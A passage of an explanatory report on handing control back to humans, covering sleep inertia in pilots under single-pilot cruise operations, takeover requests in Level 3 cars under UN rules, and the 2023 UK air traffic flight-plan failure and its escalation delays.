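| Thrust lever of the burning engine at idle | 0.5 min | 0.9 min |
| Fire button pushed | 1.0 min | 0.9 min |
| First extinguisher released | 1.2 min | 1.0 min |
| Second extinguisher released | 2.0 min | 1.8 min |
| Fire warning cleared | 6.1 min | 2.3 min |

Both groups completed the urgent actions in about the same time. The crews whose rest had been cut short cleared the fire warning almost four minutes later, but largely because one crew took 11 minutes. Without that crew, the gap shrinks to 1.3 minutes. Fischer and colleagues do not count clearing the warning as time-critical, and they doubt that sleep inertia explains the delay, because the crews had completed every earlier step on time.

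One first officer judged himself unfit to act after waking. His captain did both jobs, checked his own actions as best he could, and succeeded, but said afterwards that it had taken more effort. This crew was almost certainly in the group with a shortened rest, where the report's summary, discussion and conclusion place it. The passage on accuracy places it in the group with a full rest, but also describes it as one crew out of three, and only two crews had a full rest.

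Fischer and colleagues had planned to recruit ten crews and have each fly both versions, so that a paired t-test could compare each crew's reaction times after a shortened rest with its times after a full one. In ten months they found only five crews. They paid expenses but no fee, and eMCO is a politically sensitive subject among pilots. Each crew came once and flew one version, so any difference between the groups could simply be a difference between the people in them. With two crews in one group and three in the other, the researchers could not run any meaningful statistical test, so they only describe what happened.

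The similar reaction times are therefore weak evidence that waking a pilot is safe. An engine fire is also a fairly easy emergency to join late, because the warning identifies the problem and the screen lists the steps. The crew of Air France 447 had to work out for themselves what had failed. The scenario did include the hard decision of choosing another airport, but the researchers had too few crews to analyse it.

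Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The experiment may have exaggerated their fatigue, because it did not allow them the coffee and food they would normally use to stay alert. One captain thought a tired and bored pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem in an emergency than a colleague who had just woken up. Another slowed his work after the airport closure to give the first officer more time to wake up, and later wondered whether eMCO might lead pilots into unsafe decisions of this kind.

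### How long sleep inertia lasts

Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues (2023), in *Duration of sleep inertia*, screened 1,413 abstracts for the same project and reviewed 70 studies. In these studies, sleep inertia lasted from zero to 35 minutes, depending partly on the task. In one experiment, people napped for an hour at midnight or at three in the morning. Their response speed on a memory task took 24 minutes to recover, and their logical reasoning took 27. A very similar experiment found that response speed recovered after 9 to 15 minutes.

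In most of the studies, sleep inertia counted as over once performance no longer differed significantly from a baseline, such as the same person's performance when well rested. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so sleep inertia may last longer than these studies reported. Almost all the studies took place in laboratories, and Fischer told the 2024 workshop that none of them had tested pilots. Her team had hoped to relate the results of standard tests to the tasks a pilot has to do, but found that they could not.

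The project's own reports conflict on how sleep inertia affects people. In the A320 report, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier cite the review for the claim that it generally affects speed less than accuracy, but the review found that speed suffered at least as much as accuracy in most studies. The simulator experiment measured reaction time, which was a reasonable choice if the review is right but a poor one if the A320 report is right, because a woken pilot would then be more likely to lose accuracy than speed.

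People who have just woken up are also poor judges of their own condition. In the studies Fischer and colleagues reviewed, people's ratings of their alertness did not clearly match their performance. Zon and Roelen warn that pilots may overestimate their ability to perform. The first officer who declared himself unfit may have been right, but a captain should not rely too much on a first officer's word that he feels fine.

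Short naps, bright light and caffeine are the most promising remedies in the review, although no study has tried them in an aircraft. Short naps help because they end before deep sleep, and people who wake from deep sleep tend to have worse sleep inertia. But deep sleep also makes rest restorative. As Fischer pointed out at the workshop, eMCO is meant to reduce fatigue, and waking pilots whenever they are about to enter deep sleep would defeat much of that purpose.

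EASA already has guidance for a shorter version of the same arrangement. In "controlled rest", one pilot of a two-pilot crew naps in the cockpit while the other flies. The guidance limits the nap to 45 minutes and adds a 20-minute recovery period, during which the pilot who has just woken should not take control, followed by a briefing. An eMCO rest period would last 120 to 150 minutes, including time to wake up and recover, which leaves much more time for deep sleep. The two A320 pilots with a full rest averaged 17.5 minutes of deep sleep, and the reported spread implies that one had about 35 minutes and the other almost none. An emergency during deep sleep could have woken the first pilot in a much worse state than any the experiment tested.

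### Captains who would not sit and wait

If pilots cannot judge when they have recovered, a fixed waiting time is the obvious answer. Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tried this with nine crews in an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The captain played the resting pilot while a second pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone. The captain did not sleep. A researcher took him to a briefing room or a coffee bar and brought him back two or three minutes after the call. For 15 minutes from the call, he had to act as though he had sleep inertia. He could look at the displays and take part in a briefing, but could not operate the aircraft's systems or join in decisions.

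Each crew flew two scenarios. In one, a hydraulic system overheated ten minutes into the captain's rest, and the pilot flying had to call him. When the captain came back, the other hydraulic system began to lose fluid, and the aircraft was soon relying on its electrical backup. The pilot flying had to carry out a long list of actions while the captain watched, and start planning a diversion on which the aircraft would need more runway than usual. The median rating for mental demand in this phase was 7.9 out of 10, with individual ratings ranging from 0 to 10. The median fell only to 6.8 after the captain resumed his duties.

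The other scenario began with a passenger who felt dizzy. The cabin crew called the cockpit four times as the passenger lost consciousness, recovered, and then became critically ill. This was less demanding for the pilot flying, with a median of 3.0 before the captain was back on duty. Four of the nine pilots called the captain after the first or second message because they expected more work to come, and five waited until the last one, when they had no choice but to divert. Those who called early tended to have a lower workload, since the captain had finished his 15 minutes before the worst of it. Some pilots admitted they would probably have waited longer on a real flight, where interrupting a colleague's rest upsets the schedule for the remainder of the journey.

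Three of the pilots who called late chose a new destination before the captain had returned. One of them picked Lisbon without noticing that strong crosswinds had closed the airport. The crew found the mistake when they went through the decision together, and diverted to Faro instead, losing a few minutes. Zon and Roelen cite this as an example of how vulnerable a pilot is when deciding alone. But in another crew, the captain made the same mistake after returning from his rest, and that crew also changed its mind. Having a second pilot did not prevent either mistake, but it let both crews check the decision with each other before landing.

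The captains often did not wait the full 15 minutes. In five of the nine runs with the sick passenger and six of the nine with the hydraulic failures, they entered data or joined in decisions early. One was doing the monitoring pilot's work less than three minutes after the call. These captains were wide awake, so they had less reason to hold back than someone who felt groggy. But they were in a simulator and had just had the rule explained to them in detail. A captain responsible for a real aircraft with a serious fault would probably find it even harder to watch a less experienced colleague deal with it.

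Several pilots told the researchers that a fixed period was artificial and would not work on real flights. Pilots in the A320 experiment said much the same about their 20-minute period, and suggested that talking to each other might help the resting pilot wake up faster. Zon and Roelen also expect pilots to ignore such a rule in an emergency. An airline therefore cannot assume that a woken pilot will really do nothing during the recovery period set in the manual.

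### What the returning pilot needs to hear

A returning pilot needs time to catch up on what has happened as well as time to wake up. The A350 crews had a checklist for a transition briefing, which the researchers had based on those that airlines use when pilots change over on long flights. In the scenario with the sick passenger, six of the nine crews completed the briefing, one started it but did not finish, and two left it out. For the hydraulic failures, Niedermeier and Buch give a time for the briefing in only three of the nine runs. The crews seem to have been least likely to hold a proper briefing during these failures, when there was most to explain.

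This is understandable, since the only pilot who can give the briefing is also flying the aircraft and handling the failure. Zon and Roelen recommend that the pilot flying finish the urgent actions first and give the briefing once the other pilot has recovered from sleep inertia. In the meantime, the returning pilot should catch up by reading. The aircraft could display a summary of how its systems changed during the rest period, and written messages from air traffic control would be easier to review than radio calls missed during sleep. EASA's guidance on controlled rest requires an appropriate briefing but does not specify its contents.

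Returning pilots may not realise how much they have missed. In the scenario with the sick passenger, the captains rated their own awareness of the situation during the waiting period at a median of 49.6 on a scale up to 70, while the pilots who had been flying all along rated theirs at 39.0. Niedermeier and Buch had expected the opposite. The captains had more experience and less to do, which may explain the difference, but they may also have felt well informed because they did not know what had happened.

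The A320 crews had no set briefing procedure. Those whose rest had been cut short said it took them longer to work as a team again, partly because one pilot had just woken up and partly because he had gone so long without following the flight.

### Fifteen seconds to put on a mask

A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves a resting pilot no time to recover from sleep inertia or be briefed. According to US Federal Aviation Administration figures cited by Zon and Roelen, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness after a rapid decompression at 35,000 feet. In that time the pilot would have to wake up, realise what was happening, find an oxygen mask and put it on. Zon and Roelen think it unclear whether someone with sleep inertia could do this in 15 seconds.

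The flight may not depend on the resting pilot, because the pilot flying is awake and trained to put on a mask at once. Zon and Roelen also assume that any aircraft approved for eMCO would begin an emergency descent automatically, which fits Bainbridge's advice to use an automatic response when harm follows within seconds. But if the pilot flying is too slow with the mask, there may be nobody conscious on the flight deck. A pilot asleep on an ordinary long-haul flight is in the same danger, but two other pilots are awake.

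The pilot flying may also collapse, and a machine then has to detect this, keep the aircraft stable and wake the other pilot. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, fellow pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds. Zon and Roelen found no equipment that could match a colleague in the next seat, who can see closed eyes, sweating or odd behaviour and can ask whether something is wrong. Monitoring control inputs is of limited use in the cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch anything for long periods. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes or so, but they might arrive too late, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

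The pilot flying also cannot leave the seat while the other pilot rests. Healthy pilots go to the toilet every two hours or slightly longer on average, which is a little shorter than the longest planned rest period. A pilot who could not wait would have to leave the aircraft to a colleague who had only just woken up.

### The June 2025 conclusion

Zon and Roelen concluded that eMCO could not currently be shown to be as safe as normal two-pilot operation. Their main reasons were that no available system detects incapacitation as well as a second pilot, that nothing replaces two pilots checking each other's work, and that nobody knows what a pilot with sleep inertia can safely do.

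This does not show that eMCO is dangerous. Some of the evidence is missing because the manufacturers did not describe their systems, and better systems might change the answer. Supporters can also point out that regulators already let one pilot fly alone while the other takes a controlled rest. Zon and Roelen accept that an emergency during a controlled rest resembles one during eMCO. But a controlled-rest nap is limited to 45 minutes, whereas under eMCO one pilot would be scheduled to fly alone for much longer. Van Drongelen and colleagues found no adequate study of how this affects the pilot flying.

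The manufacturers want to change an arrangement that works, so it seems reasonable to expect them to produce the missing evidence. Zon and Roelen wrote their report as input for EASA's rulemaking on eMCO, although its conclusions do not bind the agency. They want guidelines on which decisions and actions a pilot may take immediately after waking, in normal flight and in an emergency. Writing these would require testing pilots under worse conditions than those in Braunschweig. Fischer and colleagues suggest waking pilots at night, when the body is least alert, giving them failures that demand faster action, and comparing them with crews who have stayed together in the cockpit.

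## Drivers asked to take back control

A Level 3, or conditionally automated, car drives itself, usually on a motorway, while the person in the driver's seat looks at something else. When the car nears the limit of what it can handle, it issues a request to take over. The driver may have only ten seconds to get ready, whereas a pilot woken from a rest in the cruise would often have several minutes.

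Level 2 cars can also steer, brake and accelerate automatically, and some let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but the driver has to watch the road all the time and step in without a prompt. Level 3 lets the driver stop watching, which is what the customer pays for. Owners of the first Level 3 cars on sale in the United States could play games and watch videos on the central display, according to Thubron in *Mercedes-Benz becomes first automaker to sell Level 3 autonomous vehicles*. They were not allowed to nap or move their seats, and a camera checked that they were ready to respond.

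Liability also depends on the level of automation. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is driving, whereas a Level 2 driver remains responsible even while the system is on.

### The request and the ten seconds after it

The main international rules for these cars are in *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). They apply to automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's steering and speed on motorway-type roads for an extended period without further commands from the driver, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. The original version of the rules took effect in January 2021 and limited the cars to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. Amendments that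 took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes.

When the car detects that something has failed or that it is about to leave the conditions it can drive in, it asks the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. The regulation calls this request a "transition demand". As soon as the request begins, UNECE requires the car to suspend any built-in display that the driver is using for other activities, such as watching a film.

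The driver normally gets at least ten seconds to take over. After that, the car may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, often in its own lane. It should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, roughly half of what a car can manage on a dry road. After a severe fault, the car can start this manoeuvre at once. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing. If the driver responds just by taking hold of the wheel, the car also has to confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by checking where they are looking, before it hands over.

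Drive Pilot, Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, gave the driver at most ten seconds to take back control, the minimum the regulation allows. If the driver had not responded by then, perhaps because of a medical emergency, the car made an emergency stop while staying in its lane, according to Green Car Congress' *Mercedes-Benz begins sales of DRIVE PILOT Level 3 conditionally automated driving* (2022). Drive Pilot had duplicate brakes, steering and power supply so that the car could still steer and stop after a single fault while it waited for the driver.

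A Level 3 car therefore cannot rely on the driver alone. It must be able to cope for ten seconds and then stop by itself. How safe that stop is depends on the traffic. In a jam at 60 km/h, the cars behind are already moving slowly and their drivers expect to brake. A car stopped in a motorway lane at night, with traffic approaching at 130 km/h, is stable but not very safe.

### How quickly drivers respond

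Most experiments measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first action on the controls. The average is usually around three seconds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* to find out what makes drivers faster or slower. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when the car alerted them with sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Visual tasks and handheld devices slowed them down, while age had no consistent effect.

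Regulation 157 protects only partly against the effect of handheld devices, because the car can stop a film on its own screen but not one on the driver's phone. UNECE leaves each country to decide in its traffic law what drivers may do while the car is driving itself.

Drivers who take over several times in an afternoon at a laboratory learn to expect the request. The owner of a reliable Level 3 car might go months without an unexpected request, so the first takeover in each experiment is probably a better guide to how that owner would respond than the average of all the takeovers.

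Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), a lecture on the same analysis, notes that it used the mean time from each study and that individual drivers could have taken much longer. The lecture describes collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times. Zhang and colleagues also found that the spread tends to grow with the mean. Suppose, with invented figures, that drivers watching the road take three seconds on average with a standard deviation of one, and drivers using a phone take six with a standard deviation of two. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would take five seconds in the first group and ten in the second, an increase of five seconds compared with three for the average driver.

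Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-emergency takeovers in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*. Twenty-six people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulator at 70 mph, sometimes while doing another task. When asked, they handed control to the car or took it back. They needed 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take control, according to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Drivers with another task were slower, and their times varied more. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that the researchers advise designers to consider the whole range, not just the average.

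These drivers had no reason to hurry, so the 25.7 seconds does not show how slowly a driver would respond in danger. Zhang and colleagues call for more research on the difference between drivers' ability to take over and their motivation to do so, and the unhurried times probably reflect both. The times still matter for Regulation 157, because many requests will come when nothing looks wrong from the driver's seat. If a car at 70 mph waited ten seconds after the request and then braked at the regulation's normal limit, it would be stationary on the motorway after about 18 seconds, before the slowest driver in the study had responded.

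### Holding the wheel and understanding the road

Drivers can put their hands on the wheel almost by reflex. They then need to find out which lanes are free, how fast the traffic behind is approaching and why the car issued the request. Some of this takes only a glance at the mirrors. But a motorcycle that entered the blind spot ten seconds earlier may not be visible in any mirror, though a driver who had been watching the road would know it was there.

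Martens and Zhang stressed that their analysis covered only how long drivers took to take over, not how well they did it. In experiments that varied the amount of notice, drivers with less notice reacted faster but drove worse afterwards. Drivers who had been using automation also handled the same situation worse than people who had been driving all along. A short takeover time may therefore mean that the driver was alert, or only that the driver had no time to look before acting. The pilot flying Air France 447 took the controls almost as soon as the autopilot disconnected, but his quick response did not prevent the crash.

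Checking the driver's gaze, as Regulation 157 does, makes it harder for someone to take over while still looking at a phone, but it cannot establish whether the driver understands what they see. A longer period of shared control, in which the car keeps steering while the driver checks the mirrors, might help, but only when the car can drive safely for that long.

### Drivers woken from sleep

Drivers of Level 3 cars are not supposed to sleep, but in an online study of 280 people, 40 per cent said they intended to sleep during automated driving. Researchers have therefore tested what happens when a car wakes its driver, who then has sleep inertia much as a woken pilot does.

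Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021), in *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, recorded drivers' brain activity with electroencephalography to confirm that they were in stable sleep before they had to take over. They assessed each takeover with the Take-Over Controllability Rating, which runs from a perfect takeover to an uncontrollable event. After sleep, the takeovers were rated as "driving errors", a category in the middle of the scale that is worse than imprecise driving but short of endangering anyone. The drivers' manual driving was also impaired afterwards.

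*Resync* (2021), a paper on waking people in automated cars, summarises two experiments by Wörle and colleagues. In one, sleep delayed drivers' reactions by about three seconds, and 60 seconds seemed to be enough time for them to take over. In the other, drivers had only 15 seconds and drove significantly worse. Since the added delay is short compared with either allowance, these results suggest that a woken driver can usually take the controls within 15 seconds but cannot yet drive well.

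Drivers may be able to take over within sixty seconds but need longer to recover from being sleepy or asleep. In *Differential effects of driver sleepiness and sleep inertia on driving behavior*, Wörle, Metz and colleagues compared alert drivers, sleepy drivers and drivers who had just napped during ten minutes of manual driving in a simulator. Both the sleepy drivers and those who had napped had trouble keeping a steady speed and position in their lane. The drivers who had napped quickly recovered their lane-keeping and drove more slowly to compensate, but the sleepy drivers did neither.

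This is the best argument for letting people sleep in an automated car. A tired driver who fights off sleep for an hour may be in a worse state to take over than one who napped and has had a few minutes to wake up. But a Level 3 car with a ten-second limit cannot give the driver those minutes. The drivers who napped also compensated by slowing down, and on a real motorway it can be dangerous to drive well below the speed of the surrounding traffic.

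Short naps, one of the remedies suggested for pilots, might also help drivers. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) examined how deep sleep affects driving, vigilance and how drivers feel after a takeover in *Is the NASA nap the solution for sleep inertia in automated driving?* In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), the same group studied how people who have just woken perform critical tasks. Such tasks are closer than ordinary lane-keeping to the situation that matters most, because a driver woken without warning is more likely to face an obstacle or a fault than an empty lane.

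### How far the car travels

At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres every second. The table gives the distance it travels during an average takeover by an awake driver, during the ten seconds of Regulation 157, and during the minute that seemed enough for a sleeping driver. It also gives the distances at 60 km/h, the regulation's original limit, and at 95 km/h, the highest speed Drive Pilot reached.

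| Speed | 3 seconds | 10 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 50 m | 167 m | 1.0 km |
| 95 km/h | 79 m | 264 m | 1.6 km |
| 130 km/h | 108 m | 361 m | 2.2 km |

Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h detects a stationary lorry in its lane 300 metres ahead, cannot work out a way round it, and asks the driver to take over. At that speed the car would reach the lorry in 8.3 seconds, before the driver's ten seconds were up, so it has to act without waiting for the driver. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 163 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 137 metres, or 3.8 seconds. An awake driver with an average reaction time would have control for less than a second before then, which is hardly enough to check whether the next lane is free. If the car braked twice as hard, it could wait six seconds, but the driver of the car behind would have less time to react.

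The driver in this example can do very little to avoid the collision, but is more useful afterwards, when the car is stationary or slow and somebody has to decide how to get past the lorry. In the terms used for the lift, the car's own braking extends the time available beyond the driver's time to readiness.

For a sleeping driver, the car would need to predict the takeover more than two kilometres ahead. It can do that for a motorway exit or for roadworks on its map, but not for a tyre that has just fallen off a trailer. A car that let its driver sleep would therefore need to handle every sudden event alone, and it would no longer be a Level 3 car in any useful sense. It might still wake the driver for the last few kilometres to the destination, where a delay matters much less.

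Speed also helps explain why regulators and manufacturers began with traffic jams. At 60 km/h the same car needs only 35 metres to stop with the same braking, so it can handle an unexpected hazard 300 metres away without the driver's help.

### Level 3 cars in late 2026

By late 2026, BMW and Mercedes-Benz, the two German manufacturers that had led the way with Level 3, had dropped it from their updated flagship models. BMW offered its system, Personal Pilot L3, from 2024 until the middle of 2026, according to *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3* on the Czech motoring site Auto.cz. The system worked only in slow traffic on approved stretches of German motorway, at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz left its system, Drive Pilot, out of the updated S-Class and EQS. Stellantis shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025 before putting it on sale, S&P Global reports.

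The companies gave commercial reasons. S&P Global puts the price of a Level 3 system at €6,000 to €7,000 and describes weak demand for a system that worked in so few places. In the United States, Drive Pilot cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware and worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, according to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Mercedes-Benz had also ended its contract with Luminar, which supplied the lidar. None of this shows that drivers failed to take over when needed. These cars drove slowly and in few places, so their record could provide little evidence about takeovers at 130 km/h.

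Takeovers add to a car's cost because the manufacturer has to pay for sensors and duplicate systems that let the car stop safely when the driver doesn't respond. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said that not every customer would pay for this equipment. A Level 2 car can do without some of it because the driver is supposed to be watching the road.

Both companies say they may return to Level 3. Mercedes-Benz is working on a version that works at up to 130 km/h and in more kinds of weather, but has given no firm date, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. Post pointed to rapid progress in China. The country's new national standard sets safety requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, according to the glossary *Automated Driving Roles*.

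For now, these manufacturers are concentrating on more capable Level 2 systems. BMW's lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h on suitable roads. Drivers using such systems are in a clearer legal position, because they know they must watch all the time. But Bainbridge thought people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs correcting. These drivers also aren't guaranteed ten seconds to take over, so if the car makes a mistake, they have to notice and correct it at once.

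### What the newer UN rules ask of the driver

The global rules that the UN forum approved in June 2026 cover automated driving in general, not just lane keeping. According to the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, they distinguish systems that need a "fallback user", a person who takes over on request, from systems that do not. A car that needs a fallback user must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or nobody responds, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state much like the minimal risk condition of the older rules. It must also record data around safety-related events, which could help investigators establish when the request began and what the driver did.

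Readiness is a stricter test than contact with the wheel, but the car can still assess it only from outward signs. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a late correction to the draft, on whether the user is looking at the area relevant to driving. The BSI's vocabulary entry *Fallback user* (2023) sensibly requires that the user be able to intervene within a time span appropriate to the other activities the system permits. By that standard, ten seconds might be enough for someone watching the car's own screen but not for someone with a laptop and a cup of coffee.

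GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the new rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on monitoring cars in use and on the manufacturer's safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the system is safe. A manufacturer could tailor its takeover procedure to what its drivers actually do. But much then depends on how closely the authorities examine its evidence, and on whether that evidence includes slow and distracted drivers as well as average ones. In its response, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, warns regulators not to underestimate the demands on users expected to supervise these systems.

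The rules have two legal forms. One is a global technical regulation, which countries have to write into their own law. The other is UN Regulation 185, under which participating countries recognise each other's approvals. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object to Regulation 185. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

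Drafters have also considered takeovers that don't involve a fault. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let a car transfer control to the fallback user when a police officer or someone else directing traffic gives it instructions. People are usually good at reading gestures, and a car approaching an officer can often slow down while the driver looks up. This is much easier for a returning driver than an obstacle at 130 km/h, provided the car recognises the officer early enough.

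## The 2023 UK air traffic failure: the expert on call was at home

At 08:32 on Monday 28 August 2023, a computer that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control stopped working, and automatic processing did not resume until 14:27. The day was a bank holiday and one of the busiest of the year for British aviation. Controllers kept aircraft safe by limiting the number of flights, but the cancellations and delays affected more than 700,000 passengers, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Aviation regulator publishes Independent Review into August 2023 NATS Flight Planning System*.

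NATS, the company that controls traffic in most UK airspace, had engineers on site when the computer stopped. The specialist on call was at home, the expert on the computer's design was off duty, and nobody contacted the manufacturer for more than four hours. Nobody had to wake them, as a captain must wake a resting pilot, and they had one fault to deal with rather than many requests at once. They also had hours to work, because NATS could limit traffic in the meantime. Much of the delay came from the order in which NATS called them.

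The Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates UK aviation, asked an independent panel to investigate. The panel's report, *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), includes a timeline of the day. NATS also published its own investigation.

### How a valid flight plan stopped the computer

Before a flight, the airline files a plan that lists waypoints, the named positions along the route. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, adds more waypoints and sends the plan to each country that needs it. In the UK, a message switch forwards the plan to a computer called FPRSA-R at Swanwick in Hampshire. FPRSA-R picks out the part of the route in UK airspace and converts it for the system that supplies the controllers' screens.

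The plan that arrived at 08:32 was for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris, due to reach UK airspace four hours later. It contained the airline's own list of waypoints and Eurocontrol's longer list. The software found APSOV, the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace, in both lists. The longer list gave the exit point as SITET, which the airline's list omitted, as the rules allow. In that case, the software was designed to search the airline's list for the next waypoint beyond the boundary. That was ETRAT, which was also missing, so the software searched for the one after it, DVL.

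DVL meant Deauville in France in Eurocontrol's list, but in the airline's list it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, some 4,000 nautical miles away, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain. The software treated the two as the same place, so the route appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it, and the software could not extract the UK section.

FPRSA-R then raised a critical exception, an error after which the program is designed to stop. It disconnected itself and went into maintenance mode so that it could not pass a false route to a controller. The backup took over, received the same plan and stopped in the same way, less than 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

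NATS lists six conditions that had to coincide for this to happen. The flight had operated before without trouble, because its exact route varied from day to day. NATS had foreseen the underlying problem of duplicate waypoints. Its design document required the software to handle them, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed this logic when it wrote the code.

Both companies told the panel that testing could not reasonably have found the fault, and NATS pointed out that FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018. An addendum to the Civil Aviation Authority review weakens this argument. In June 2024 NATS tested the original 2018 software and found that it would have recognised the route as nonsense, sent the plan to staff for manual handling and carried on with the next one. Frequentis Comsoft largely rewrote the software in 2021, and the new version lacked this check,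 which NATS had not known about. The 15 million plans therefore include several years of plans that the older, safer version processed.

### A backup with the same fault

The main and backup computers stood in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds, which protected NATS against a broken power supply or a fire in one room. But both machines ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so a flight plan that stopped one would also stop the other. Engineers call this a common mode failure. The three speed probes on Air France 447 had a similar weakness, since they could all ice up in the same cloud.

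One remedy is software diversity, in which the backup runs a program written by a different team. NATS does this for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio communication with aircraft. For flight plans, it decided that developing, integrating and checking a second program would cost too much, and neither company knew of any air traffic provider that had one. Separate teams can still make the same mistake, particularly if they work from the same faulty specification. Here the specification was right and the code was wrong, so a second team would have had a fair chance of avoiding the error.

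A simpler solution would have been to keep the plan that caused the failure from reaching the backup. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have done this. It had not wanted the system to lose any message, because later messages update earlier ones and can become corrupted if the original is missing. NATS added that the software could not distinguish a problem with one plan from a problem with many, so skipping a plan and continuing was not practical.

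The panel still thought the system should have quarantined the plan. This seems right, because giving the backup the next plan in the queue would have been a good way to find out how many were faulty. NATS would have been no worse off if the backup had also stopped, and if it had kept running, staff could have entered the one flight to Paris by hand.

### Who NATS called, and when

NATS used an escalation ladder, a fixed sequence of increasingly specialised people to call. Engineers were on site day and night, and each knew 50 to 60 systems well enough to make a first diagnosis and restart them. The on-call specialist knew about five systems in more depth. Specialists worked on site on working days and at other times were on call at home, within an hour of the site. The design expert knew the system better still but worked office hours, had no on-call duty and was not allowed to alter a live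 system. The manufacturer was the last resort.

| Local time | Since the failure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | 0:00 | The flight plan arrives and both computers stop. Staff begin entering plans by hand. |
| 08:59 | 0:27 | An on-site engineer tries to reboot the software. |
| 09:06 | 0:34 | The on-site team calls the specialist at home, who starts helping remotely. |
| 10:12 | 1:40 | The remote options have run out, and the specialist agrees to come in. |
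| 10:45 | 2:13 | Eurocontrol announces limits on flights from 11:00. |
| 10:58 | 2:26 | The incident team discusses whether it needs the design expert. |
| 11:47 | 3:15 | The specialist arrives. |
| 11:53 | 3:21 | NATS contacts the design expert. The specialist begins a series of full restarts. |
| 12:32 | 4:00 | The stored flight data runs out. |
| 12:39 | 4:07 | The design expert and the manufacturer hold their first call. |
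| 12:58 | 4:26 | The manufacturer tells NATS how to isolate the faulty plan. |
| 13:26 | 4:54 | The computer processes test plans successfully. |
| 14:27 | 5:55 | Automatic processing resumes. |
| 18:03 | 9:31 | The last limits on flights end. |

The specialist spent about an hour guiding the on-site engineers from home. The next step was a full restart that included switching off the hardware. Nobody could do this remotely, and NATS did not allow the on-site engineers to do it alone, so he had to drive in. Traffic was heavy, and he arrived 95 minutes after agreeing to come. He and his colleagues then spent 35 minutes on full restarts, none of which worked.

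The manufacturer's staff, rather than the person who had made the long journey, found the solution, and they did so on a video call. NATS says this took less than 20 minutes, while Frequentis Comsoft estimated up to 30.

NATS staff followed their procedures, but the procedures allowed long gaps between calls. They set no time limit for moving to the next level, gave no guidance on skipping one, and did not list in one place which suppliers offered support and how to reach them. Nobody was in charge of the whole incident. Members of the incident team suggested calling the design expert or the manufacturer, but the team stayed absorbed in the technical problem, and 55 minutes passed between its discussion of the expert and the call.

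There are good reasons not to call the manufacturer about every fault. NATS fears that suppliers would become less responsive, that its own engineers would lose experience and confidence, and that explaining a simple fault to an outsider could take longer than fixing it. Frequentis Comsoft said the engineers' earlier work had helped it rule out several causes quickly. Requiring the on-site engineers to call the manufacturer only when a critical system was still down after, say, 45 minutes would meet most of these concerns, because they would still repair the easy faults themselves.

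### Why the restarts failed

Restarting FPRSA-R did not clear the fault because the French Bee plan that caused it was still held in another machine, the message switch. The switch kept each plan in a "pending" queue until FPRSA-R confirmed that the plan had been processed. FPRSA-R stopped before it could confirm the French Bee plan, so the plan stayed at the head of the queue. Whenever the engineers restarted FPRSA-R and the connection came back, the switch sent the plan again and FPRSA-R went back into maintenance mode. The switch had no function for setting aside a message that repeatedly failed.

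To stop the flow of messages, the operator of the message switch had followed the standard procedure and created a "pause" queue, which holds messages until someone releases them. But this caught only new messages and left the French Bee plan where it was. The engineers wrongly believed that the switch was now sending nothing. Since FPRSA-R was still failing, they reasonably ruled out a single bad flight plan as the cause and looked for a more complicated fault inside FPRSA-R.

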